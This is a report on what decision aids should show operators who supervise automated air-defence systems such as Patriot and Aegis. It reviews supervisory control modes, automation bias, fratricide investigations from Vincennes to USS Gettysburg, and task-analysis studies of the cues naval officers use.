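# What decision aids should show operators who supervise automated air defence

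## How an automated air-defence system reaches a proposal to fire, and what is left to the operator

An air-defence system protects a place, an army in the field or a ship against aircraft and missiles. Radars detect objects, launchers fire at them, and in modern systems a computer does most of the work between detection and firing. It keeps a continuously updated record of each object, called a track, with its position, speed, height, identity and history. It labels the tracks, ranks them by threat, and proposes which objects to fire at and with which weapon. A human operator accepts, rejects or overrides the proposal, often within seconds. A decision aid is any display or software function that helps the operator make that judgement. Human-factors researchers call the operator's job supervisory control, which means setting, monitoring and interrupting an automated process instead of doing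 the task by hand.

Much of the open literature on the operator's job concerns Patriot, a US Army missile system in service since the early 1980s, and one Army engineering psychologist, Hawley, wrote a good part of it. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work with the system, including the inquiry he led after Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. He had become less optimistic about such automation. He writes as an insider with grievances, having warned the Army in 1992 without effect.

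### The crew, and one track from echo to launch

Three soldiers control a Patriot battery's fire from a van. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) interviewed and observed such crews for the Army Research Institute in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. The tactical control officer runs the station, protects friendly aircraft in the sector, talks to the battalion and keeps air-defence plans and airspace orders up to date in the system. The tactical control assistant helps to confirm tracks, readies the launchers and presses the engage switch. The third soldier handles communications and the log. Crew members are often junior. Every control officer the researchers observed was a lieutenant, and in one case a private routinely served as the assistant.

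The battery's crew works under a battalion-level centre, where the U.S. Army puts a tactical director and an assistant at two consoles. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

Suppose an aircraft appears 60 km from a defended airfield, flying towards it at 250 m/s. The radar receives echoes, and the software combines successive echoes into a track with an estimated position, speed, height and heading. From then on the crew works with the track, which the officer sees as a symbol on a scope. The officer can check the radar's settings and watch for faults, but has little other control over how the track is formed. A track can also appear when there is no real object. Hawley describes a false ballistic-missile track that the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference.

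The next step is identification, which labels a track as friend, hostile or unknown and gives its type. The evidence includes the track's speed, height and manoeuvres, whether it keeps to an air corridor, and the response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Each piece of evidence is a cue, and cues can mislead. For example, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer the query. According to another U.S. Army manual, Patriot has automatic and manual identification modes, so a battery can leave the labelling to the software or keep it for the crew.

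The operator has more to look at during this step than at any other. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides based on public manuals and press reports, lists the console's colours as green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. A crew in doubt can query the aircraft, call up the track's flight history, or check other sources such as airborne radar. Hawley writes that after 2003 the Army began to teach trainees how to question the system's classification, having previously taught them to trust it.

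Threat evaluation then ranks the tracks. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, reviewed how such software works and found two criteria. Capability is what the object could do to the defended site, given its weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. Intent is whether those controlling it mean to attack, which the software must infer from heading, speed, altitude, fire-control radar emissions and patterns of movement. They regard capability as fairly straightforward and intent as often very subjective, and they call threat evaluation in ground-based systems a poorly defined process. The ranking covers tracks that another part of the system has already labelled hostile, near hostile or unknown, so any labelling error carries over into it. The crew sees the resulting order but cannot tell from it alone whether a track ranks first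 because of its speed, its heading or a missing IFF reply.

Weapon assignment is the better-understood half. In its standard form the computer looks for the allocation that minimises the expected weight of the threats that survive:

$$\min \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the weight of threat $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one shot from launcher $j$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of shots that launcher fires at it. No launcher can fire more missiles than it holds. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Some systems therefore take threats one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, and give each the best remaining weapon. Others optimise over all threats together.

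Whether the system assigns launchers threat by threat or jointly affects how easily an operator can understand its proposals. In an invented case, two threats have almost equal weight and two launchers have one missile each. Launcher A would destroy the first threat with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. For launcher B, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. If the system works threat by threat, A takes the first and B the second, and on average one threat survives. The joint solution swaps them, and the average falls to 0.4. But the operator sees the top-ranked threat assigned to the launcher less likely to destroy it, which looks like a mistake. Developers usually keep the inner workings of these systems secret, as Roux and van Vuuren note, so outsiders cannot say how often crews see such confusing proposals.

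The last step is the engagement. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system either engages the target automatically or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode, and the operator can override any automatic decision. Hawley adds that the crew can abort the missile in flight.

A warship runs the same sequence from its combat information centre, the compartment where the crew follows the radar picture and controls the weapons. More people share the work there. Some watch and label tracks, an officer coordinates the air defence, and the captain or a delegate gives permission to fire. Ranking threats is simpler because a ship's system usually evaluates only threats to the ship itself, whereas a ground system has to weigh several widely separated sites of unequal priority. Roux and van Vuuren report that naval systems often run fully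 automatically and that the main threat is weapons launched from a distance. Airliners crossing overhead complicate identification at sea too. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down.

### Consent and veto

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator approves. This is called consent mode, or management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which is called veto mode, or management by exception. The two modes correspond to levels five and six of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto it. If the operator does nothing, whether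 from overload, confusion or looking at the wrong screen, the system fires in veto mode but not in consent mode.

The Army has changed its position on using Patriot's automatic mode. In *Controlling armed robots*, a letter published in Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley recalled that the official position around 1985 ruled the mode out. The Army reversed that position in the 1991 Gulf War because Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, and by 2011 it was slowly backing away from automatic mode again. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where mistaken identity is far more likely, and its automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement under way. Hawley still wants to keep the mode because he considers ballistic-missile engagements too fast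 and complex for a person to approve step by step, and he thinks a crew that interferes too much could lose to a mass attack.

He also mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that the setting can apply to one class of target at a time. If so, a wrong type label distorts the ranking and can also move a track from consent to veto without anyone having chosen that. Some of the 29 soldiers interviewed for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) warned that a crew that loses sight of which mode it is in could shoot down its own side.

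Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide the work that automation can support into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In air defence, detection and tracking are part of acquiring information, and identification and threat evaluation are part of analysing it. Weapon assignment and the decision to fire are part of choosing an action, and the launch carries it out. They argue that the degree of automation at each stage should depend on how reliable the automation is, the consequences of its failures, and its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill.

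Switching between automatic and semi-automatic mode changes only the late stages of the process. The same software can produce the picture, the labels and the ranking in both modes. An operator who consents based only on the display is checking the computer's conclusion against the same computer's version of the evidence. To catch a wrong label, the operator needs the cues that went into it or a report from another source.

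### The time budget

In the earlier example, the aircraft is 60 km away. If the battery must engage it by 15 km, the aircraft covers the intervening 45 km in 180 seconds at 250 m/s. A missile at 1,500 m/s covers the same distance in 30 seconds. These round numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. The table divides each time evenly among tracks that arrive together, assuming that one person judges them one at a time.

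| Tracks arriving together | Seconds per track at 250 m/s | Seconds per track at 1,500 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 15 | 2.5 |

Only part of this time is available for deciding. Bertuccelli's slides list about 20 seconds for detecting a launch, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify and identify the track, and 20 for selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile. The slides give no measurements to support these figures, so the figures are good only for a rough check. Subtracting just the 20 seconds for launcher selection and data loading leaves 160 seconds for the aircraft and 10 for the missile. With six such missiles, the operator would have less than two seconds for each. Early warning can add considerably to the available time, since the same slides give the flight time of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile as six to seven minutes.

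*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal engagement, because with less time the operator can end up approving proposals without judging them. It exempts time-critical defensive systems. The table shows why the exemption is needed: an operator facing six fast tracks has only five seconds in total for each. But the exempted systems are the ones whose operators are most likely to approve proposals without judging them.

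Giving every track equal time is a poor use of the operator's time. If five of six slow tracks are clear-cut and take five seconds each, 155 of the 180 seconds remain for the doubtful one. An aid that separated clear-cut tracks from doubtful ones could help a great deal, provided it identified the doubtful ones correctly.

### Why an approval can be perfunctory

Even an operator with three minutes to decide may press the button without judging whether to fire, and a log of button presses would not show whether the operator had judged the case. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reserves the phrase "effective human supervisory control" for crews who are the ultimate decision makers, and excludes those who uncritically accept what the system recommends.

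A real judgement requires situation awareness. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what it will do next. In the example, the officer would first perceive that the aircraft is descending and has not answered IFF. They would then comprehend that this fits an attack run but also a damaged friendly aircraft coming home. Finally, they would project that a friendly pilot would turn towards the runway within the next half minute, so they could wait to see whether the aircraft turns.

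Supervisory work gradually weakens this awareness. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, and the general who commissioned Hawley's inquiry described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) also describe a Catch-22, in which the Army brings in automation because it outperforms people, then keeps people at the console to notice when it is wrong.

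An operator in this position is vulnerable to automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The second form is easy to overlook, and consent mode does not prevent it, because the operator can only refuse a proposal that the system has made.

Training matters as much as the display. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found in its 2017 assessment that Patriot training was inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in three earlier rounds of tests. Hawley and Mares report that the US Navy, after more than ten years of research following the Vincennes shootdown, concluded that situation awareness comes from technical and tactical expertise. If that is right, a display can help a skilled officer see sooner what matters, but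 it will not make up for a novice's lack of expertise.

Researchers sort the results of a yes-or-no judgement like this into four outcomes. Firing at a hostile track is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Firing at a track that is not hostile is a false alarm, and holding fire on it is a correct rejection. Fratricide, shooting down one's own or allied forces, is a false alarm. An overloaded operator is more likely to produce misses under consent and false alarms under veto. A crew can always reduce its misses by firing more readily, but it will also cause more false alarms. It can reduce both only by telling hostile and harmless tracks apart more accurately, so the number of hits in an experiment cannot show on its own that an aid improved anyone's judgement.

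How readily should a crew fire? If $p$ is the probability that the track is hostile, and correct decisions cost nothing, firing has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{M}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ that of a miss. Bertuccelli's slides suggest that a missed missile might kill thousands and a downed friendly aircraft fewer than ten. With 1,000 and 10 the threshold is about 1 per cent; if the miss would also cost ten lives, it is 50. So a crew that expects a chemical warhead has a reason to fire at tracks that are probably harmless, and no display will remove that reason, though a good one can move $p$ nearer to 0 or 1. Bertuccelli himself doubted that the theory fits Patriot crews, who seemed to him not to shift their threshold or lose trust in the system when it produced false targets.

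Five kinds of evidence can inform what a decision aid should show the operator. Accident investigations reconstruct what real crews saw and did under threat, but they start from failures, and hindsight makes the decisive cue look more obvious than it was. Interviews and task analyses identify what experienced operators look for, as far as people can report their own thinking. Controlled experiments can isolate one feature of a display and count hits and false alarms, but they often use simplified tasks and volunteers who have never done the job. Simulator tests with serving officers are closer to the real work but usually have small samples. Field trials test an aid in a working command post, where so much changes at once that it is hard to tell whether the display caused a better result. Many of the core studies date from 1985 to 2011 and used rule-based aids, so their findings about people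 probably apply to newer AI better than their findings about the software do.

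## What accident investigations say operators saw and missed

Accident investigations are the main public evidence of what crews did when they fired on friendly or civilian aircraft. How much they reveal about display design depends on where the correct information was at the time. If it was in the crew's own computer, a better screen might have been enough. If only another unit had it, the crew also needed a working link to that unit. If nobody had it, a screen could at most have made clear that it was missing.

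### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew had mistaken it for an attacking F-14 fighter.

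Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation that summer, could compare the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Several people in the combat information centre remembered the aircraft descending and picking up speed, but the recordings show it climbing steadily to about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, inside a civil air corridor, with its transponder giving a civilian reply.

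The ship's computer had the right altitude, but the large screens that the captain watched showed only a track's position and course. An operator had to call up the altitude as a number on a small separate read-out. The read-out showed no trend, so to tell a climb from a dive, the operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the new one during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the Navy look into putting altitude information on the large screens.

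A change in the airliner's track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while another American ship, USS Sides, had it as 4131. The linked computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Later analysts suggested that the system then gave 4474 to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone still using the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's height. This reconstruction would explain the reports of a dive, but the recordings cannot show which number a person had in mind.

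The crew made a similar error with the IFF evidence. One operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contain only the civilian code from the airliner. Fogarty's explanation was that the operator had left his equipment set to listen at the airport's range while the airliner flew away, and may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A display that showed where each reply came from would have exposed the mismatch.

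Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the errors to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected. He may well have been right on both points, but a system can work as designed and still suit its users badly. The Navy evidently saw something to fix, since it later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. Of the cases here, Vincennes is the best evidence for a display fault, because the recordings show that the correct altitude was available and that crew members misreported it.

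### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so would have been heading for the battery. Hawley points out that the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at a target with that classification.

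A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, concluded that the label was wrong because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. Nothing corrected the label. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, most likely because of a power fault on the aircraft, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little to check its radar picture against.

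Everything the crew could see therefore suggested an attack: a threatening label, a track coming towards them and no friendly reply. They believed that a missile was about to hit their radar, and if they had been right, waiting for more evidence could have killed them. The public accounts don't describe any indication on the console of how loosely the software applied the label. Such an indication might have made the crew hesitate, but they would still have needed a reply from the aircraft or a report from outside the battery to know that the track was a Tornado.

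After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the director meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

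The standby arrangement had turned veto mode into a makeshift form of consent, but the order that gave consent to fire looked like an order about equipment. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it as events sped up. The director needed a warning that an engagement was pending and that "ready" would release a missile. Even a very good display of the aircraft would not have helped with that. Hawley says the automatic mode lacked "decision leverage points", stages at which an operator can influence the engagement as it unfolds.

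Hawley gave two different accounts of why Patriot hit the F/A-18. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the missile track was false and was later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In this later account, the seeker that the interceptor uses for the last part of its flight found no missile and picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew knew what they had hit.

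If the software put the wrong label on a real aircraft, the track's speed and height might have revealed the mistake. But if interference created the track, its speed and height were also false, so studying them longer would not have helped. The crew would have needed a warning that the radar data were suspect, or data from a second radar showing nothing there.

### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign. According to Hawley's 2007 report, nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and the other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. (His 2017 essay calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which does not fit the Tornado.) The Army considered the rate unacceptable, so Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked for a human-factors inquiry.

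The figure correctly describes what happened, but it is almost useless as an estimate of how often Patriot crews make mistakes. If each engagement carried the same independent chance of being a fratricide, two in 11 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 52 per cent. One fewer fratricide among the 11 would have halved the rate. The engagements also differed, because commanders changed the procedure between the first shootdown and the second.

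The 18 per cent rate is also a problem because it divides false alarms by the number of shots, so it depends on how many real missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had launched ten times as many and the crews had engaged 90 instead of nine, the same two fratricides would have given a rate of two in 92, or about 2 per cent, even though the crews were no better at judging tracks.

To estimate the chance that a crew will fire on a friendly aircraft, you would divide the number of such firings by the number of friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave a rough idea of the second number in the unclassified summary of its Patriot study. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. By that measure the error rate was tiny, but the errors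 killed three airmen. With so many observations, even a very rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

An Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counterattack. The airliner was on its normal departure route with its transponder working.

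Iran's civil accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had not realigned the equipment to north after the unit moved. Bearings on the operator's display were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like an object approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required. By the Iranian account, all this took about a minute.

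The operator's display was consistent with itself, so it gave no sign that the bearings were wrong. To notice the rotation, he needed outside information to compare with the display, such as the planned positions of civil departures. Drawn over the radar picture, these would have shown that the track was not where the airliner should have been. The Iranian report treats the misalignment mainly as a failure to follow procedure.

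That report may not be fully reliable, because the state whose forces fired the missiles also ran the investigation. A Canadian forensic team, which had no access to the evidence in Iran, published its own analysis in 2021. The team found no sign that the attack was premeditated and agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, but it laid much of the blame on the senior officials who had put him in that position and left the airspace open.

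### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

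The cruiser's two main means of recognising friends, Link 16 and identification friend or foe (IFF), had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. Watchstanders quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described intermittent IFF faults: old replies stayed on the display, some military replies did not appear, and others did not match up with the shared radar picture.

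As the jets came back, the watch in the combat information centre was changing over. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser was also reducing its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the airborne early-warning aircraft had a fault. The cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return. Observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

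The F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the strike group that night. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the unofficial naval blog Station HYPO, ships under the alert then in force were to shoot at anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If that is right, an aircraft labelled "unknown" was likely to be shot at, so the reason for the label was very important.

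The new watch did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). An aircraft can be unknown because it did not answer the ship's query, which is some evidence of a threat, or because the ship could not have received an answer, which is no evidence of one. The published accounts of the investigation do not single out a missing display feature, but a warning beside the track that IFF was unreliable would have let the crew tell the two cases apart.

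Other people in the strike group had better information. At 11:25 p.m. the group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what the cruiser had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet according to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

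Opinions differ on how much the equipment mattered. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention IFF. Joint training was indeed short, as the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the deficiencies in IFF and position reporting meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

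The Navy's later actions support Martin's reading more than its summary does. TWZ reports that officials told reporters the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, judging his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. That standard is severe, because a captain under attack works with what his team and screens bring to his attention, and the investigators found that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation.

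### The F-15s over Kuwait

There are few official findings on the most recent case. On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said that friendly fire destroyed them and that all six crew members ejected safely (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A later edition of the report, listed as *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, adds nothing about the cause.

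It's unclear whether the case involved an air-defence console. Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, that a preliminary inquiry pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 who had fired three missiles. Kuwait opened its own investigation. If a fighter pilot fired, the relevant display was in a cockpit, and the case has little to do with operators who supervise ground or ship systems. We can't draw lessons about decision aids from the case until an official report describes who fired and what information they acted on.

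### Competing diagnoses

Hawley's explanation of the Patriot shootdowns is the fullest, and it centres on unquestioning trust in the system. In the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, and had not asked the team to dissect the two shootdowns again.

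Hawley starts with the designers, who automated one function after another and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the warnings were not added to training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", and crews continued to believe that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them by rote drill. In Hawley's view, automation bias was to be expected by the time the 2003 Iraq war started, and he warns against putting too much blame on operators who did what they had learned to do.

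The Army's board of inquiry placed more blame on individuals, recommending a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It argued that enough evidence was available after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. His objection is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his own diagnosis of automation bias. If the evidence that the track was false was clear only in retrospect, the crew may have had no good reason to doubt the track, which would rule out automation bias in the strict sense. Hawley defines the term more loosely, as unwarranted reliance on automation, which covers a crew that never learned to look for such evidence. This plausibly describes these crews, but it makes the failure one of training at least as much as of judgement.

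The board and Hawley agreed about training. Hawley reports that the board considered Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training, and he recommended more expert crews. Inadequate training is also among the Gettysburg findings. This diagnosis is hard to refute, because one can say after almost any accident that a better-trained crew would have avoided it. A more specific claim would be more useful, such as that crews had never practised a case in which the label was wrong.

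The Defense Science Board spread the blame more widely. Its unclassified summary named three shortfalls: IFF performed poorly, the units defending the airspace lacked a good shared picture, and Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions. The board wanted operators to have more awareness and control of each engagement. On this view, even a sceptical crew would have struggled, because it had little to check the system against. The Tornado case supports this view, because the crew's radar picture, its IFF query and the software's label all agreed, and the evidence the crew lacked was outside the battery.

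System developers preferred to improve the classification, using artificial intelligence and sensors that recognise an aircraft without its cooperation. Hawley complains that this left the combination of machine and crew unreliable. He is right that no classifier is perfect, but better classification does give crews fewer wrong labels to over-trust, and in both Patriot cases the errors began with a false output from the system.

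Trust in the system explains the Patriot accidents much better than the others. On Vincennes, the computer showed the aircraft climbing while people reported it diving, so more trust in the computer might have saved the airliner. On Gettysburg, so far as the published accounts show, the screen label was "unknown" and the idea that it was a cruise missile came from the crew. The crew did trust that IFF and Link 16 were working. Crews that accept a conclusion too readily need a display that shows the evidence for it, while crews that assume their sensors are working need one that shows when they are not.

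Missing network data contributed to the Tornado shootdown and, by the Iranian account, to the loss of Flight 752. But connectivity was not enough in the Gettysburg case. People elsewhere in the strike group could see that something was wrong, and the warning went out on at least one circuit, but the order to stop took minutes to come. A decision aid that receives a contradictory report has to show it to the person who can halt the engagement.

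### What case reports cannot show

Hindsight may also have affected the Gettysburg investigation, which found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognised that the contacts were friendly. Judging how persuasive those points were at the time requires knowing how many others suggested a missile, and how often the same mixture had appeared when a real missile was coming. Hawley's description of the Patriot shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen" needs the same caution. He has a better claim to foresight than most because he warned the Army in 1992, but a forecast that something will eventually go wrong is hard to score for accuracy.

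Accident reports also leave out the cases that crews handled correctly. In an invented example, 1,000 friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF during a campaign and crews shoot down two of them. Both accident reports would mention a silent transponder, but crews would have handled the same problem correctly 998 times. Without those 998 cases, nobody can tell what the successful crews looked at, or whether a proposed display would have helped the unsuccessful ones. The display might even have misled some of the successful crews.

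The cruiser Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire. Air Force Times and Task & Purpose both mention this, but neither explains what stopped the engagement. For designing a decision aid, that case may be as informative as the shootdown. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991, and he wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Tests are a better source than wars for estimating error rates, because a test can in principle record every track, including those on which the crew correctly held fire.

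The Army board's reports on the Patriot shootdowns and the full Defense Science Board study are classified, so outsiders depend on short extracts and on Hawley's retelling. They cannot check which labels, warnings and read-outs were on the consoles when the missiles launched. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions of the Gettysburg investigation. Fogarty's unclassified report on Vincennes lets readers compare the recorded altitude with what people said aloud.

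## What interviews and task analyses say operators need to see

Interviews and task analyses can cover the tracks that crews judged correctly, which accident reports leave out. Researchers can ask experienced officers how they normally tell an airliner from an attacker. The US Navy sponsored a good deal of this work after the Vincennes shootdown. The Army did some for Patriot and for THAAD, a missile-defence system still in development in the 1990s.

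### How a cognitive task analysis works

A cognitive task analysis sets out what a worker has to notice and decide in order to do a task, whereas an ordinary task analysis lists the worker's actions, such as selecting a track or pressing a switch.

Researchers often begin by interviewing an officer about a difficult past incident, which they go through together several times. They first establish the order of events, then pick out the moments when the officer's view of the situation changed. For each moment, the researcher asks what the officer saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, and what a novice would have missed. Discussing a particular case gets closer to the information the officer really used than asking how to identify aircraft in general, because an officer answering the general question may simply recite the procedure.

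In a think-aloud session, the officer works through a simulated scenario and says what they are thinking. This relies less on memory, but talking takes attention and can change how the officer works. Researchers can also ask the officer to rank a list of cues, or record the order in which the officer requests cues one at a time. The record of requests is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows what the officer did as well as what they believe they do.

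In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) set out to identify the "decision requirements" of anti-air warfare officers on an Aegis cruiser, meaning the decisions the officers make, the strategies they use and the cues they need. A designer can use such a list to work out what the screen should show. For instance, if a decision depends on whether an aircraft is climbing, the screen has to show the trend in altitude, which the read-out on Vincennes did not.

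### Recognition as the usual route to a decision

In the recognition-primed decision model that Klein (1993) described in *Decision Making in Action*, an experienced person sees a situation as a typical case of a kind they already know. They therefore know what to watch, what should happen next and what action usually works. They imagine carrying out that action and do it if they foresee no serious problem. They look for a second option only if the first seems likely to fail. This is much quicker than the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and picking the best.

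Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, found that naval officers, too, usually made decisions by recognition. In the 1993 analysis of Aegis crews, 87 per cent of the exchanges of information used to assess a situation involved matching what the officers observed to something they had met before. In another 12 per cent, the officers built a story to explain events that matched nothing familiar. In 94 per cent of cases, they chose an action by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

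These percentages depend on how the analysts classified what people told them, and an officer who briefly compared two options may not have mentioned it. Still, the gap is so wide that some misclassification would hardly matter. It implies that a display for comparing courses of action would help with only a small part of the job, because officers who know what a track is usually know what to do about it. Recognition can be wrong, as it was when the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

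### Eighteen cues and an expected profile

To support this kind of matching, a designer has to know which features officers match. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) combines several years of interviews, experiments and modelling with US Navy personnel, who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, of which an officer typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early officers used it, and six cues carried the most weight.

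| Order | Cue | What it tells the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The country the aircraft probably came from |
| 2 | IFF mode | Whether it replies as a friendly or perhaps neutral aircraft |
| 3 | Intelligence report | What other sources have reported |
| 4 | Altitude | Its height, and whether it is climbing or descending |
| 5 | Air lane | How close it is to a known commercial route |
| 6 | Radar signature | What type of radar it is using |

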